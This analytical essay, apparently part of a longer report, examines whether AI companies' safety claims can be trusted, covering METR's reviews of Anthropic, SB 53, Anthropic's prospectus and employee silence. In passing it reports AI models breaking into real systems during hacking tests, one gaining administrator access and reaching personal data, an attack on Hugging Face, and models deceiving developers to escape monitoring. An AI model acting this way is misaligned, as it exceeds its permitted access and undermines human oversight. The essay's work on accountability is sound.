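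Anthropic said its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a rival could save months by learning which methods had worked. It is also a safety reason if faster rivals are dangerous. But almost any fact about how Anthropic builds its models would help a competitor a little, so Anthropic could give the same reason for removing facts that were merely embarrassing. METR saw the redacted material and could have told readers if it thought the explanation was false.

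On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to ask about the basis for the redactions. In reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The admission was candid, but it did not help the committee check anything.

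In September, Cotra warned that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". In November, METR published an estimate that relied on such judgment. It had little choice, because leaving the estimate out would have given the public even less information.

### Is METR independent?

METR is a donor-funded nonprofit, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work. METR does accept access and free tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for the use of their models. It says some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

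Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, starts from that disclosure and answers no. Gyges was responding to the comparison with bank supervisors in Amodei's September essay. The argument has four parts:

1. METR's staff are too close to the people they review. An accounting firm with similar personal ties would probably have to turn down the audit.
2. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people.
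3. METR's money is not fully separate from Anthropic's. Free tokens are worth a great deal, and some of METR's funding can be traced to donors who have invested in Anthropic.
4. METR has no power that Anthropic cannot take away. A bank can't send its supervisors home, but Anthropic can.

The ties are sometimes direct. Holden Karnofsky used to run Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that once supported the organisation METR grew out of. He now works at Anthropic, is married to its president, and helped write the October 2025 report that METR reviewed. Gyges also suspects that a $10 million grant from a RAND programme was Coefficient money intended for METR, but admits having no proof.

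METR has also disclosed a conflict of interest in its own work. During the November assessment, a team member discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This was a sensible precaution, but a reviewer considering a job offer may ask gentler questions, and a colleague can't tell from the finished text which questions were never asked.

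Gyges is right that METR is nothing like a bank supervisor, but that doesn't make its findings worthless, because readers can also look at what METR published. A group that wanted to protect Anthropic would have been unlikely to call the company's risk report "far from adequate", or to open the November assessment by saying how much evidence was missing. These criticisms are better evidence of METR's independence than any policy on conflicts of interest. Friendship may still have influenced subtler choices, such as how far to trust a claim that METR could not test.

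A more serious weakness than friendship is that METR doubted its methods could detect a higher risk. Its agreement is informative only if it would probably have disagreed with a report that was wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer endorses 95% of the reports that correctly call a risk low and 70% of those that wrongly do so. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 95/70, or about 1.4, so a reader who was 50% confident that the risk was low should move only to about 58%. Reviewers with no ties to Anthropic would face the same problem if they used the same methods.

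### Reviewers inside the building

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. Six METR employees received Anthropic computers and desks in its offices. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture.

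| Question | Review of 20 October, under the old terms | Embedded reviewers, under the new terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What could it see? | The internal risk report | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would |
| Could Anthropic block publication? | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic cut the text? | Yes | Yes, to remove certain sensitive information |

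Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, put the loss of the veto in the headline, telling French readers that the company would be unable to silence the reviewers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) led with the power to require redactions, alongside the wider access. Both descriptions are true. Anthropic can no longer suppress a bad verdict, but it can still redact the evidence for one, and readers may find a bad verdict easier to dismiss when they can't see what supports it.

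By Anthropic's definition, an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it needs the company's permission, computers and tokens to do this work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR recognised that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic also kept some control over the questions. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. There may have been a practical reason, but the check would have produced a figure that readers could compare with the company's safety promises. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI likewise limited the dates that outside investigators could ask about. In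 both cases, readers know what went unexamined only because the reviewers reported it.

Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, pointed out that reviewers need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. METR can get better information by working inside Anthropic, but a second team without the same access can't repeat that work. Reviewers also depend on staff who will talk to them frankly, which is one reason OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October alarmed people outside the company.

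### Grading the audits

The word "review" covers both a careful reading of one document and eleven weeks inside a company. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels so that readers could tell which kind they were getting. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it is actively trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

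Grades like these would have helped readers of METR's reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues warned that their October review was lightweight, but a newspaper could still report that METR "agreed with Anthropic", as it could after the much deeper investigation in November. An agreed grade beside each verdict would be harder to leave out than a warning. Neither review came near the highest level, because METR depended on Anthropic for its evidence.

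A grade for an audit's depth does not show who chose the auditor or who can cut the report. Under the old system in Gujarat, a factory could have paid for a longer audit and still received a false report. Governments could copy the Gujarat reforms by charging AI companies a levy, using it to pay reviewers and assigning those reviewers at random. But random assignment needs a large pool of reviewers, and few organisations have the necessary expertise. It would change little if the pool were only three groups whose staff share an office.

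Back-checks would be easier to introduce because they need only a second team and the same evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A gentler option would be for Anthropic to show the redacted material in confidence to Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with the company on model safety and security. The institute could then say publicly whether METR's estimate follows from the evidence, without publishing anything that would help competitors.

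## Penalties, promises and employees who can speak

METR can call a risk report inadequate, but it can't penalize Anthropic for writing it. A government can fine a company that misleads the public. A company can also make a promise that would be damaging to break, and an employee can risk their job by contradicting the company's public statements. Each can make safety claims more credible if a misleading company stands to lose more than a candid one, but often neither stands to lose much.

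### California's rule on misleading statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to CounselStack's copy of the law, developers of the most powerful models may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how the developers manage it. Large developers, with revenue above $500 million a year, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

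The word "misleading" extends the rule to paltering. A developer that announced one team's clean test and left out a second team's success could break the law without stating anything false. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were also reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that relies on good evidence and turns out to be wrong does not break it. Under such a rule, the British ministers who sincerely believed that beef was safe would also have had to show that it was reasonable to sound so certain after a cat had caught a similar disease.

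The rule covers only very large dangers. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a developer lied about how often its model deletes customers' files, ordinary consumer law would apply instead.

The maximum penalty is small. Legislators cut it from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill, and added the good-faith exemption at the same stage, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If the state had a 10% chance of proving a violation, the expected fine would be $100,000, and a misleading sentence that helped to win one large customer would easily earn more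 than that. But a lawsuit could do a company far more harm than the fine, because the state could demand internal documents and compare them with what the company had said.

SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these include a loss of control that injures or kills someone and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only as deception, and OpenAI could reply that its agents were taking a hacking test. A developer might therefore obey the reporting rule without telling the state about such an attack.

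California has begun to act against OpenAI. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and on 29 September he served a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 15 November. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). There seems to be no judgment on these allegations yet. A win for Bonta would reveal little about the rule on misleading statements unless it depended on something OpenAI had said about catastrophic risk.

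### Why lawyers prefer vague claims

*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a case that shows how companies may respond to such rules. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in California and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to tell regulators what really happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court compared the two accounts and let key claims go ahead.

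The court also let investors challenge Cruise's statement that its cars had "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines that term. It did not let them challenge "fully driverless", because investors would have taken that phrase to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

The duty to report therefore helped expose a misleading account, but the case also gives companies a reason to be vague. Pao and colleagues, who are partners at a law firm, advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public because it is harder to measure against a definition. They note that courts often treat general talk about safety as puffery, praise too vague for anyone to rely on. On this advice, OpenAI's "we significantly strengthened our protections" is a safer sentence than "6 failures in 3,000 tasks". Unless courts also punish vague reassurance, the rule will penalize claims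 that outsiders can check the most.

A company might also decide to say nothing about catastrophic risk. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argued that the rule encourages this. The leading developers have kept discussing the subject so far, and SB 53 limits how silent they can be by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

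### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public have less freedom to stay silent. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before its first public sale of shares. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages describe risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that this section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

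The length is poor evidence of candour. Under US law, people who buy newly listed shares can sue if the prospectus left out an important fact, and the company may have to pay even if the omission was an honest mistake. Nobody can sue because a warning did not come true. Suppose that adding a warning costs $10,000 in lawyers' time, and that leaving it out would cost $1 billion in court if the event happened. If p is the chance of the event, the company should add the warning whenever

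p × $1,000,000,000 > $10,000, so p > 0.00001

That is 1 in 100,000. A company that puts the chance at 1 in 10 and a company that puts it at 1 in 50,000 will both print the warning, so readers can't use it to tell the two apart.

Anthropic's prospectus states that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few other companies, if any, have suggested to investors that their product might end the human race, but Anthropic could hardly have left this warning out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, has publicly given a figure above 10% for the next decade. Before the filing, The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, a current employee would be on record contradicting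 it.

Comparing the prospectus with Anthropic's other statements is more useful than counting its pages. Some of the wording below comes from a draft that Reuters saw in September, which The Straits Times described in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What Anthropic or Amodei said elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
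| Size of the danger | AI could pose "existential risks to humanity" | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity |
| Timing | AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could take over the internet |
| Reliability of tests | Models' awareness of tests is "a significant limitation" in judging their safety | The catastrophic risk from misaligned models is "low" |
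| Speed | A "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is "inherent to remaining at the frontier" | Companies must improve their models more slowly |

These statements don't directly contradict one another, so the gap is nothing like the one in the cigarette companies' files. But Amodei gave public figures for the size and timing of the danger, while the warnings to investors are vague about both. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and concludes that Anthropic is downplaying the danger to sound like a normal company. Mills, who compared the prospectus with other companies' filings, calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz compared it with what readers already knew of Anthropic's views, which is the better comparison for finding a gap.

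The last row of the table shows the sharpest tension. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down. The release is compatible with his call for a joint slowdown, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone. An investor could reasonably conclude that the slowdown is not part of the company's current business plan.

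The most informative parts of the prospectus describe things that have already happened, because a lawyer can't add those just as a precaution. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. A warning that something "could" happen may mislead people if it already has. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had described the misuse of customers' data as a possibility when it knew of an actual case.

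Anthropic's warnings do not seem to have cost it much. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in November and that its shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price. Nobody can know what investors would have paid without the warnings, but most of them had probably heard Amodei's views before. Investors also can't protect a portfolio against human extinction, so this warning is more useful to people who aren't buying shares. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, addressed to those people.

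### Two promises from the chemical industry

A company can also make a promise to give itself more to lose if it misleads people. The promise is most useful if outsiders can tell when it is due and whether the company has kept it.

In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1975 DuPont, the largest maker, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It then spent years opposing regulation. In early 1988 three US senators reminded the company of its promise, and on 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists, organised by NASA, reported that the ozone layer had thinned over much of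 the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out production.

DuPont deserves credit for keeping a promise that many companies would have explained away, and the promise helped because the senators could quote it. But keeping it cost DuPont less in 1988 than it would have in 1975. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, the company was well placed to sell substitutes, and governments had already agreed in 1987 to halve production. The promise also didn't specify who would decide when the evidence had become reputable, a weakness DuPont used for 13 years.

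DuPont's promise on CFCs also didn't show how it would treat other dangers. In 1981, while that promise was in force, the company was keeping reports of birth defects among the children of its Teflon workers confidential, so a customer who trusted it about C8 because of the CFC promise would have been mistaken.

The Responsible Care programme shows what can happen when a whole industry makes much less specific promises. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association started it in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members agreed to follow principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories report to the government each year.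 They adjusted the figures for each factory's size and industry.

King and Lenox found no evidence that joining Responsible Care made companies clean up faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others. The factories reported the data themselves, and emissions are not a good measure of a plant's risk of a disaster like Bhopal. Members may also have differed from non-members in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Still, the Responsible Care logo on a factory gate gave residents no good reason to expect cleaner air.

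### Scoring AI companies' promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models, protecting them from theft and reporting their limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. A company scored a point if the researchers found enough evidence in what it had published by the end of 2024.

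The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024, about a year after OpenAI. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed rather than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored badly. The problem is worst for security, where a careful company has good reason not to describe its defences. Some companies also scored low because the commitments didn't suit them, since they mostly don't build models. High scores are hard to interpret too, because the study could not show whether the companies would have done the same things without promising anything. Wang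 and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as keeping them, which would solve many of these problems.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be deadly. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached only 52%. Hardly any of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or how capable a model would have to become before they paused development.

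The low scores partly reflect the choice of standard, since nuclear engineers have had decades to learn how to measure their risks. A more serious limitation for outsiders is that a framework's score depends on what the company wrote, so a developer could raise it without changing anything in its laboratories. Neither study checked whether companies kept their promises once doing so became expensive.

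### Anthropic rewrites its scaling policy

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is one such case. The company published it in September 2023, and its central idea was that Anthropic would not train or release more capable models until it had safeguards to match. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes a critic who heard from employees more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

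The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Unlike Odysseus, Anthropic could release itself. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the original policy only implied that the company would pause, and it reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. That clause was public in 2023. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with less precise ones, and within a week SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

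In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead. The company also argued that the science of testing was not yet good enough to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It replaced the old commitment with promises of regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals and some outside review.

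Critics noticed that Anthropic relaxed the policy as it grew richer, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that every step came at a higher valuation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company's value had been rising almost continuously, so a revision at nearly any date would have fitted the pattern. It is more telling that Anthropic removed the commitment when its models were getting close to the point where it might have had to act on it, since a promise to stop doesn't constrain a company while its models are weak.

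Kaplan's reason is serious, because the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on. But that was also true when Anthropic made the commitment in 2023, so an outsider who gave the company credit for it then should take some of that credit back. The risk reports partly replace the commitment. METR could criticise the August report because Anthropic had published it, whereas nobody could have criticised an implied promise to pause in the same way. The reports inform people about the danger but don't oblige Anthropic to do anything about it.

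Legal penalties may have weakened the company's promises too. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced, Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic had written a separate "frontier compliance framework", which contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. California can punish a large developer for misleading people about whether it follows the framework it adopts under SB 53, so Anthropic has a reason to put as little as possible in that document and state its more ambitious aims elsewhere. Amodei defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, and said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

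### Employees who stay quiet

Outsiders can read a safety framework, but usually only employees know whether anyone follows it. In a survey published by Movchan Agency in October 2026, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares in their company.

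The headline figure is less alarming than it sounds. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so an engineer who let a colleague exaggerate a product's speed counts the same as one who hid a dangerous test result. Someone who raised nineteen concerns but not a twentieth would also count as having stayed silent. People in many industries keep quiet in meetings, and the survey includes no comparison with them. "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff who test the most capable models. The answers about shares are more useful because they identify a specific threat that a company could remove.

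Employees may sound satisfied even when they have doubts. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) reports on 44 sessions at a consulting firm in which employees first rated topics and then discussed them with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee gave a good rating and later voiced a substantial concern. A developer that reports high staff ratings for "safety culture" may therefore be reporting only what employees are willing to say on a form.

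How much outsiders can learn from employees' silence depends on what would happen to employees who spoke. Suppose that 20 employees would know if a model had a serious problem, and that an outsider initially sees a 50% chance of one. For simplicity, assume that nobody speaks if there is no problem and that each employee decides independently whether to speak.

| If employees who speak are | Chance that each would reveal a problem | Chance that all 20 would hide it | Chance of a problem if nobody speaks |
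|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Punished | 1% | 82% | 45% |

If a company protects employees who speak up, their silence is strong evidence that nothing is badly wrong, even though each person would probably have kept quiet about a problem. If it punishes them, silence barely changes an outsider's estimate of whether something is wrong. Real employees also watch what happens to one another, so one dismissal can silence all 20.

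When speaking out is dangerous, people who do it anyway deserve more attention because they are giving something up. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". People who sacrifice a career can still be wrong about the danger, but they are unlikely to be doing it only for the press coverage.

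Employees may be free to speak about some subjects but not others. Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of human extinction while working at Anthropic, but Amodei's range starts at 10%, so agreeing with him in public was fairly safe. Revealing that a particular model had failed a test would take more courage. Anthropic's tolerance of general warnings therefore doesn't show that its staff would speak up about a specific failure.

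### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR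 was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

A candid company would also dismiss someone who gave away its model weights or a customer's data, so the dismissals alone don't show that OpenAI was hiding anything. Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts without knowing what the researchers passed on and which rule forbade it. OpenAI could help without releasing the material by asking METR to say publicly whether it received anything it didn't need for its work.

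Whichever account is right, the dismissals make later silence at OpenAI harder to interpret. Remaining colleagues who are unsure how much they can tell an outside reviewer are safest saying less, even if they don't believe the three were innocent. Their caution also weakens any outside review of the company.

California's SB 53 only partly protects employees who speak up. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes employees' new ability to report a large developer for making misleading statements about its safety framework, or for failing to follow it, as a major success. Staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can also report catastrophic dangers. But the law protects reports to government authorities and to managers or colleagues with the power to act on them, and it does not clearly protect someone who talks to METR.

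The law also leaves out many people who might notice a problem. The Assembly's analysis records that legislators removed contractors from its protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A press officer who saw a worrying figure disappear from a draft announcement would probably not count as someone responsible for managing critical incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is too hard for an employee to establish. An engineer may know only that a monitor is failing, not how many people the failure might hurt.

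SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. Connecticut's new law goes further, as Pao and colleagues explain, by making large developers give their directors a summary of all such reports every quarter. If a company later plays down a danger in public, a court could check what its directors had read. Developers could also publish how many reports they receive and how many led to a change. A low number of reports would be reassuring only if employees trusted the channel, so the company should also let someone independent ask them whether they do.
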